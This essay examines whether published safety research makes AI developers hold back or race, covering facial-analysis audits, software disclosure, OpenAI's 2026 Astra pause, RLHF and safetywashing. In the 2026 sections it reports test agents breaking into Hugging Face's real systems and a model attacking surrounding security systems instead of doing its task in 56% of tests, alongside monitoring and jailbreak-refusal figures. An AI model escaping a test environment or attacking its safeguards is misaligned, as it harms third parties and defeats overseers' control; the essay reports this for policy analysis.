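The finding about expected moral hazard is harder to apply to AI. Policymakers in the game were wrong to hold geoengineering back, but only because the citizens kept contributing. An AI researcher who keeps a safeguard private is guessing how developers would respond to it, and they may well take more risk, as Trammell's model predicts under some conditions. None of the geoengineering experiments tested anyone in the developers' position.

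## Do developers hold back or fix problems after research is published?

In two older fields, facial analysis and ordinary software, researchers have compared companies or products whose flaws became public with others whose flaws did not. The comparisons suggest that publication leads companies to fix flaws. They provide less evidence about whether it leads companies to hold back. The best evidence on that is a series of decisions that AI developers made in 2025 and 2026.

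### An audit that named the companies

In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well programs sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, could guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of members of parliament with a fairly even mix of sexes and skin tones, and all three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 and published it, naming the companies, in February 2018.

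Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference between a program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
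| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower.

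The comparison has a serious gap, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They might have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also chose Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Buolamwini was also assessing the effect of her own work.

Still, the audit probably caused much of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both cited it when they released their new versions. The largest gains were for the group it had highlighted, although that group also had the most room to improve. The unnamed companies could read the audit too, so comparing them with the named ones may understate its effect. According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, Kairos released a new algorithm that October and said the research had inspired it.

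The repairs may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020), a paper on the ethics of such audits, found that Amazon's and Microsoft's disparities were smallest in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. It suggests that outside audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the tasks tested. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, mostly from other companies, on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

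Companies can also overstate their own fixes. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, while the outside retest found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers for which its program reported at least 99% confidence. IBM also tried to address the problem by building a more diverse collection of faces, but it used Flickr photographs of people who had no chance to consent.

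### Did the repaired products stay on sale?

After a company makes its product more accurate, it may find defending the product easier than withdrawing it. A company accused of selling biased software can point to its improved accuracy scores, but these don't address the objections of people who oppose the police scanning crowds at all. For them, the fix may make matters worse because it gives the police a better tool.

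In June 2020 all three large American companies in the table restricted sales to police. IBM left the facial recognition business. Democracy Now!'s *Amazon Halts Police Use of Facial Recognition Software for One Year* (2020) quotes IBM's letter to Congress, which condemned software used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Amazon, which had earlier defended its product against a critical test by the American Civil Liberties Union, stopped police use for a year.

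Amazon's pause came more than two years after the audit. Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, places the decision amid nationwide protests over racial injustice. Amazon instead said in a short statement that Congress seemed ready to regulate the technology and that the pause might give it time to do so. The statement did not mention accuracy. The protests are the likeliest trigger, but the audit had helped build concern about the technology beforehand. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies.

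IBM and Microsoft improved their products and later restricted them anyway, so fixing problems did not rule out holding back, though it may have delayed it. If the flaws had been impossible to fix, the companies might have withdrawn the products in 2018, but they might equally have kept selling flawed software.

Amazon, at least, probably lost little business by holding back. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, told PBS that she had found only two US agencies using or testing its product, Rekognition, and that one of them had decided against it. Twitter also gave up little. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that both outside researchers and Twitter's own staff found that its photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, and that the company stopped using it for most image previews, so users saw the whole picture instead.

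Outsiders also cannot easily tell how well companies keep to voluntary limits. Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported that the pause would continue until further notice. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, an Amazon product whose functions include facial recognition. Neither the department nor Amazon would clarify whether the project involved that function, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. A former employee has since claimed in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold its facial recognition technology to UK police. Amazon maintains that it has kept its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

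### Do companies patch public flaws faster?

Software offers many more cases than facial analysis. Someone who finds a security flaw can report it only to the vendor, the company that makes the software, or publish it. Publishing the flaw helps attackers as well as users, so the vendor has a strong reason to release a repair, or patch, quickly.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated that disclosing a software flaw makes vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that disclosing it immediately brings the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones.

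Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalyzed data these researchers had shared on flaws from 2001 to 2003. It concludes that private disclosure makes patches take 35% longer, or 63% longer in a revised model. This result depends on adjusting for severity and other differences between flaws. In the raw figures, flaws that became public took longer to patch than those that stayed private. The blogger suspected that this was because people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors deal with those first.

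That conclusion appears to be backwards. The model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive number means a faster patch. Open-source software has a positive number in the same model, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that its makers patch more quickly. If the post describes its variables correctly, its result implies that vendors patched privately reported flaws faster. But the variable may be mislabeled, in which case the conclusion could still be right, so the post neither confirms nor overturns the original estimate.

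The blogger's suspicion about private reports also matters for AI. If researchers tell developers privately about the worst problems, the published record will contain mostly milder ones, and developers will look less responsive to research than they are.

All of this evidence is about fixing flaws. A vendor that patches its software keeps selling it, usually to happier customers. That publicity brings a patch about a month sooner is therefore only a weak reason to expect publicity to persuade a company to delay or give up a product.

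### A break-in during a test

The incident that led AI developers to stop work in the summer of 2026 began as safety research. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software, and during the test the agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how the company responded to the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended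 for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

OpenAI wrote that this restraint came at great cost and delayed its research, and estimated that its expanded monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Both claims are the company's own. OpenAI also had reasons to look careful, since Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. But if OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it could have chosen something less disruptive than interrupting the training of its next products.

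The break-in seems to have changed which safeguards OpenAI was willing to pay for more than what it knew. It already monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which models used tools. It later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded they would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI's researchers had been using models without protections that its public products already had.

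A published warning about agents escaping from tests might have led the company to close this gap earlier, or the company might have added it to a long list of things to do. The incident made it hard to put off addressing the risk, but it also harmed another company. Research could in principle have shown the risk without that harm.

### What internal tests changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the precautions required at each one. In cybersecurity, the top two thresholds are High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

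When results fell short of Critical, OpenAI mostly added safeguards and continued developing its models. OpenAI's models improved their score on practice hacking challenges from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. OpenAI said that coming models might reach High, and it restricted access, increased monitoring and strengthened the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. The following February, it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It had responded similarly in June 2025, when its models approached the High threshold for biology.

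OpenAI did postpone one model in July 2025, though not because of a bad result. Anyone would be able to download and run the model, and The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman as saying that the company needed time for more safety tests because a model in public hands "can't be pulled back". OpenAI released it the next month.

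Astra, the model that became GPT-6 Astra, prompted a stronger response. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced this conclusion and a pause on any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview in April, but that model was already finished.

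The test result probably caused this slowdown, because OpenAI had written the rule more than two years earlier, and the pause came within a day of the result and applied to the same model and danger. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

The break-in makes it harder to attribute OpenAI's response to the Astra results alone. Astra had no part in the break-in, but it had happened only a few weeks before, and in its August announcement OpenAI named both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for its wider slowdown. A calmer company might have judged that the same scores fell just short of Critical.

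### How long did the restraint last?

By 1 September OpenAI was ready to release Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model labelled Critical and argued that its safeguards were now good enough. The company had restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and that paying ChatGPT customers would get it in the coming days.

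Less than four weeks passed between the announcement that Astra might be Critical and the start of its release. After the delay, OpenAI still let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and it planned to admit more defenders later.

This fits the earlier models of risk compensation, in which a safeguard ends a period of restraint. Whether people are safer depends on how good the safeguard is. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other protections, including automatic filters and closer monitoring of users it considers high-risk. But Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and because it is better at hacking than its predecessor, each failure could do more damage.

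OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in. Models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but on the exact behaviour that had embarrassed the company. The facial analysis companies also improved most on what auditors had measured, so a test of an unrelated kind of misbehaviour would be more convincing.

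OpenAI also now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment check before staff can use them. This check may matter more than the two-week pause because it applies to future models and happens before the company has a finished product to sell.

After launching Astra, OpenAI paused some work again in September and shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had insisted in mid-August that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, but it also paused some of its work that summer.

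### Where do outside publications come in?

In its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI cited internal tests, expert assessments and the break-in as reasons for slowing down, but no outside publication. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before AISI published its evaluation. These cases offer little direct evidence that published research on dangerous capabilities makes developers hold back.

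Research could have influenced developers without being mentioned in an announcement. OpenAI assessed Astra with public as well as private benchmarks, so it relied partly on tests that others could criticise. Publishing tests also makes them less reliable over time. Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

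Research may also have helped to create the rules. Shevlane and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should delay or pause training when test results are worrying, and OpenAI published its framework that December. The timing is consistent with such proposals having influenced OpenAI, but the company might have written the same rules anyway. If the research did matter, it affected Astra more than three years later, through a document that managers could apply under pressure. A study of what companies did in the month after a paper appeared would miss that effect.

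Outside researchers are also at a disadvantage because they often get access to a model just before release, when the company has already spent the money and told its customers what to expect. A developer can test the model while it is still in training. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. Their findings could still have changed its safeguards, but came too late to affect the decision to build it.

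### Risks that companies stopped tracking

A threshold helps only if the company keeps it. OpenAI's original framework treated persuasion as a capability that could cause severe harm. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the categories it tracks and said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as through its rules for model behavior and its ban on using its models for political campaigning.

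Evidence that AI can persuade people was growing at the time. In several experiments, conversations with language models changed people's opinions, sometimes more effectively than conversations with other people did. OpenAI could accept these results and still hold that persuasion does not cause the sudden, severe kind of harm it wrote the framework to address. It could also remove persuasion from the framework without ignoring the risk.

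When Astra's hacking scores rose, the company had to compare them with a threshold and explain what it would do. Because of the change, a similar jump in persuasion scores would not require this, however many researchers published evidence of it. Here, a growing body of research fairly clearly failed to produce more restraint, at least through the company's main safety policy.

Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, when it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the pledge, outsiders knew in advance that the company was supposed to pause if a test result was bad enough. They can still publish such a result, but they can no longer accuse the company of breaking its word if it continues development.

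Two months later, Anthropic still decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, and it paused some work in the summer. So a company can show restraint without a pledge, but the decision then depends more on who is in charge and what its rivals are doing.

### Which findings do developers have reason to adopt?

Companies are most likely to act on research that also helps their business. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* describes three commercial incentives for safety work, which can protect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. The review sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

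The largest share of the papers, 39%, covered better ways to train models on human feedback. Such training makes chatbots less likely to offend people and better at answering questions, so a company might pay for this research even if nobody worried about safety. Another 24% were about understanding the inner workings of models. Only one paper studied a model deliberately made to misbehave, and none covered the risks of AI systems interacting. According to the review, companies are unlikely to have much more reason to do either kind of research in future. The review counted only published work, so companies may have done more in private.

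Incentives can change when a risk becomes expensive. The review also found no papers on controlling an AI system that might be working against its developer, but it did not list this topic among the areas companies would keep neglecting. Two years later, OpenAI was spending heavily on isolating and monitoring its own models. A developer whose agents break into another company's systems faces angry customers, possible lawsuits and a risk to its own systems.

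The same reasoning helps explain the other cases. IBM and Microsoft could fix their facial analysis programs and sell a better product. Software vendors lose customers if they leave a publicly known flaw unfixed. Persuasion is harder to fix, because a chatbot that explains things clearly and wins people's confidence is a better product, and it may be hard to make it less able to mislead without making it less helpful. That may have nothing to do with OpenAI's decision to stop tracking the risk, but it gives the company less reason to act on persuasion research.

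Companies face commercial pressure to loosen safeguards even after adopting them. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It said this was more friction than it ultimately intended, and it planned to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Customers will notice every task that is stopped needlessly and will probably complain, while very few will ever know about an attack that the safeguards prevented.

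## Does safety research lead developers and their rivals to go further?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed case of safety research improving developers' products. Researchers developed it partly as a step towards controlling more powerful systems, and it then helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Critics think it sped up the race towards dangerous capabilities by weeks or months, while one of its pioneers thinks his own work sped it up by a few days.

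### How people's ratings made chatbots saleable

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue whatever a user types, so it may answer a question with another question, or with abuse. To change this, developers ask people which of the model's answers they prefer. They train a second model to predict those preferences, then use trial and reward to train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Depending on what the raters prefer, this can make a chatbot more polite, more useful or less willing to help with a crime.

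Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He was aiming at harder problems, such as supervising a model whose answers are too complicated for a person to check alone. His proposed solutions relied on expensive human judgements, and most researchers he spoke to thought this impractical. He wanted to show that the simple version worked so that people could start on the harder problems.

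In November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application they knew of. Microsoft and Google were soon competing to release their own chatbots.

### Did it speed up AI by days or by months?

In the comments under his essay, Christiano and one of his critics exchanged estimates of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive.

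| Who made the estimate | Cause | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Critic | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8 to 16 weeks |

The critic based the figure on a guess that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that if total investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, the extra money was an increase of 2% to 5%, which might speed up AI development by a week or two. The critic thought the extra money would go more directly towards highly capable AI than most investment does, and worried about Google and Microsoft racing each other. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share of the speed-up at least 4 to 8 weeks.

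All of these numbers are guesses, and Christiano calls his a wild one. The highest, 16 weeks, is long enough for AI's cyber capabilities to go through about three quarters of a doubling at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026.

Much of the gap comes from a disagreement about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thinks OpenAI could have done nearly as well by training the model to imitate good conversations. He thinks people were impressed mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The critic thinks RLHF made it much easier to stop a chatbot from saying outrageous things, a problem that had made earlier products fail.

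A few weeks later, they argued over Microsoft's Bing chatbot. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic took its public misbehaviour as a sign that chatbots trained without RLHF were not commercially viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. If the observer guessed wrong, the example supports neither side.

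They also disagree about whether someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano is confident that someone would have, and names John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, as a likely candidate. The critic objects that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and that the only other company with a similar system at the time was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. By mid-2023 Google and Meta were also using RLHF in their chatbots. This shows that the method was worth having, as the critic claimed, but it is weaker evidence that they would have invented it themselves, because OpenAI had already published it.

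Christiano himself identifies another weakness in his defence. The more advanced techniques that RLHF was supposed to lead to did not work well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected them to start working on models roughly a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale.

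He still thinks that holding back useful safety techniques is a poor way to slow AI down. He compares it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and people oppose new ones. He also expects any delay to be partly temporary, because investment would catch up once people realised what the models could do. He thinks most of the effective safety work will come when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 partly supports him, since it spent much more on monitoring after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the break-in also shows that a dangerous capability can arrive before the developer has protections in place.

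### Safety that customers pay for

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, replies that Christiano only partly confronts how much his work will hasten dangerous systems. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, describes practical alignment work as "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He compares it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, which are part of what makes the bombs a threat because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He gives no estimate of how much time RLHF saved.

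Nielsen also argues that the safety benefit is easier to lose than the commercial one. Other people can use the same methods to build a model with different rules, or remove the safeguards from one they can download. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

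That essay argues that the market supplies only some kinds of safety. Companies will pay to make a chatbot polite and obedient because customers want that. They have much less reason to fund work that prevents other people from developing dangerous technologies. Nielsen would ask whether a piece of safety work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up protection elsewhere in society. By that test, Project Glasswing's software repairs look better than Fable 5's filters, because a repaired program is harder for anyone's model to attack.

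Nielsen does not conclude that people should abandon practical alignment work. In 2023 he was "genuinely torn" about it, because working on real systems is also the easiest way to learn how to make them safe. By 2025 he was more critical, writing that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hoped very much that he was wrong.

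His argument is strongest for techniques that a company needs before it can sell a product. The dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe would also appear with these techniques. His argument is weaker for research that makes a product slower or more expensive. A better way to detect a model deceiving its developer might help sales if it reassures customers, or prevent a release if it finds deception.

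### When a capability gain looks like a safety gain

A company may also count ordinary progress as safety work, which is called safetywashing. *Safetywashing* measured how easily this could happen with the models of 2024. For each of 26 chat models, it combined the results of 12 tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into a single capability score. (The score is the first principal component, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models, here about 71%.) It then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests.

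The table shows some of the correlations. A figure of 100% means that ranking the models by capability and by safety gives the same order, and −100% means that one order is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer result.

| Safety test | What a model must do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
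| MT-Bench | Give answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoid discriminating in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety tests tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. About half of the safety tests in the study were closely tied to capability, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a larger model.

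The improvements can still be real. A model that believes fewer falsehoods may well be safer in that respect, whatever the cause. But according to the study, such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers would do more good elsewhere. The bottom row shows why it is dangerous to look only at the top rows. A developer could truthfully report that its new model is more accurate and has better moral knowledge, even though the same model also knows more about biological weapons.

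The study gives three reasons why people safetywash: companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and work by a well-known safety team tends to count as safety work whatever it contains. In one example, Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias test as a measure of safety, even though that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability. This may have been an honest mistake. The study does not show that any company built a more dangerous model because of such a result, so it is stronger evidence that developers have the opportunity to safetywash than that safetywashing changes what they do.

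The correlations also come from models that developers have long since surpassed, and they can change. The study suggests they may have done so for two older tests, which might once have measured something separate from capability. Researchers would have to repeat the measurements to know which safety tests still measure something separate from capability in the models of 2026.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, presents ways to read and change what is going on inside a model. It lists a related concern among the work's possible effects, that people might worry less about AI and race harder to build it. This is a guess, but a believable one, because researchers have little to gain from saying that their paper might backfire.

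### What happens when a rival learns that it is behind?

A developer may learn from a rival's safety paper how far ahead the rival is, even if nothing else in the paper is useful to it. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a company that learns it is behind might cut corners to catch up. Researchers have used several models of AI races to try to work out when that would happen.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give each team a level of capability and let it choose a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system avoids a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race.

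Suppose each of two teams thinks a safe victory for its rival would be as bad as a disaster. If both can see who is ahead, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because the other team could win by being reckless if the leader chose a higher level. With a lead of 0.2, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.8, the chance is 20%. Teams that mind less about losing can be safer. If a rival's safe victory is worth half as much to a team as its own, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.4.

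The next table gives the average probability of disaster when the two teams hate losing this much and their capabilities are random, ranging either from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 2. With the wider range, capability matters more relative to skimping on safety.

| What each team knows | Capability from 0 to 1 | Capability from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
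| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Most of the added risk comes from teams learning their own capability. In both columns, a team that knows its capability takes less care than it would without knowing, unless its capability is the highest possible, in which case it takes the same care. A developer would usually know its own capability from internal tests, so the effect of publication is the difference between the last two rows, which is zero in one case and about 8 percentage points in the other.

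The average effect of revealing capabilities doesn't show how much the size of the lead matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing capabilities tends to lower the risk when rivals discover they are far apart and raise it when they discover they are close. By that finding, publishing cyber evaluations in 2026 would tend to raise the risk, because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed about equally well on several benchmarks.

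The race in these models happens once, so a team has no future relationship to protect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep making choices and can react to each other, and they find it harder to stick to a slower pace when they can hide what they have built. Publishing results could therefore make a one-off race more dangerous but help companies keep an agreement to slow down. Which model fits better probably depends on whether such an agreement is possible.

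What a company publishes matters too. Gan models an extreme form of openness in which every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. Racing harder then gains a lab nothing, because its rivals advance just as fast, and each lab bears all the danger its research adds. In the model, the labs slow to the pace they would choose together, which makes a catastrophe much less likely. Publishing a test score has neither of these advantages, because a competitor learns from it that it is behind but not how to catch up.

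Real openness would fall well short of this, since companies publish late and keep some work private. It would also give the findings to foreign rivals. Gan's result also depends on competition being the main reason labs race. He assumes that labs put half their computing power into capability research, then sets how much a lead improves the odds of winning to a value that would make them choose that share. Ordinary impatience and indifference to other people's risk explain less than a tenth of the pressure needed, so competition has to explain the rest. If real companies race for other reasons, such as a belief that AI will cure diseases sooner, publishing everything would slow them less.

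### How people behave in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment with pairs of players offers some evidence about how people actually react to a rival. In each round, unsafe development earned a player 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. The player who got furthest won another 100 units, which far outweighed the earnings from individual rounds.

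The results did not support either of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Players did not clearly respond to the higher risk of a setback, and those who were more willing to gamble in a separate task were not significantly more likely to choose unsafe development.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that players made from the second round onwards. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development. This result was fairly robust.

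The evidence in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe development, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was only just significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

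These results don't test the effect of publication, because every player could see the opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk, and no group played without this information. A follow-up could hide the opponent's progress from half the pairs and see whether they played more safely. It could also let players announce a safe choice before the round began, since a published safety commitment might encourage a rival to copy it. The copying between players suggests that restraint can spread as well as recklessness, but the researchers warn that they have not proven that one player's move caused the next.

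### Did warnings about AI help to create the companies?

Research on a danger might attract new rivals as well as speed up existing ones. Nielsen recounts at least one case outside AI. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. After McPhee published this in a book, at least two people worked out plausible designs for homemade bombs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built one, perhaps because the nuclear material was too hard to get.

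The best evidence in AI comes from OpenAI's founding. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They launched OpenAI that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company. It deserves a good deal of weight because Altman wrote it privately, before he had a company to defend.

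Altman also gave credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is weaker evidence, because Altman was writing more than seven years after that decision and may have enjoyed telling a critic that he had helped cause what he feared.

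These statements, along with the founding of Anthropic by people worried about safety at OpenAI, make it likely that warnings about AI helped create some of the companies now racing. Christiano seems to agree. He thinks the best argument that safety-minded people did harm is that they helped train language models, and he thinks RLHF matters much less.

The claim that the warnings gave anyone the idea of building advanced AI is harder to support. In his email, Altman treats Google as already working towards it, so the warnings probably added a competitor to a race that he thought had begun. That could still be harmful. In Gan's model, overall risk rises as more labs join, even in cases where each one devotes less of its computing power to capability research. But if OpenAI had never existed, Google might have developed the same systems later and with less public scrutiny, or someone else might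 have taken OpenAI's place.

These warnings were also broad arguments about the future of AI. They are poor evidence about the effect of a present-day paper that tests whether a model can hack a network, because the companies that could act on it already know that such models are possible. A government with no cyber programme might learn more from the paper.

### How rivals responded to Mythos Preview

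The disclosures about Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave rivals the kind of news that worried Shevlane and colleagues. OpenAI released a more permissive security model a week later, but this may not show that the disclosures led it to take more risk. Its access programme was older than the disclosures, which may have affected only the timing or the number of people admitted. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to look more generous than Anthropic.

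GPT-5.5's strong results are even weaker evidence that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic. Training a model of that size takes months, so OpenAI had probably begun before Anthropic announced anything. Evidence that OpenAI had moved computing power into cyber training after 7 April, or had dropped planned safety tests to save time, would be much more convincing.

Four months later OpenAI slowed work on Astra, so seeing a rival's capabilities did not commit it to going as fast as possible. Seeing them may even have made slowing down easier, because Anthropic had already shown that a company could withhold a powerful model from general release and keep its lead, at least for a while. This too is speculation, since the reasons OpenAI gave were its own test results and the Hugging Face break-in.

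### Do only careful developers listen?

Another argument holds that safety research could leave a more reckless company in the lead, even if every finding makes the companies that adopt it safer. Suppose researchers show that models need an expensive new set of checks, and no law requires them. Cautious companies adopt the checks and slow down, while reckless ones skip them and pull ahead. The reckless companies' better models attract more investment and do more of the work of building the next models, so their lead keeps growing. Eventually the cautious companies fall too far behind to matter, and the companies that ignored the research own the most powerful systems.

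How much a cautious company loses by moving more slowly depends mainly on whether being ahead helps its rival go faster. If it doesn't, a company that takes 10% longer over every step will be about three months behind after three years, which is a disadvantage but probably one it can survive. If better models greatly speed up AI research, the same 10% could become a gap that the cautious company never closes. This argument assumes that safety slows companies down, which people who make it admit is open to question. They also admit that the leading companies have so far had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety.

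They point to Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, after which the government labelled the company a supply chain risk and restricted federal contractors from using its products. The dispute shows that a company can lose business by being cautious, but it was about which uses of its models Anthropic would allow, so it provides little evidence of what companies lose by adopting researchers' findings.

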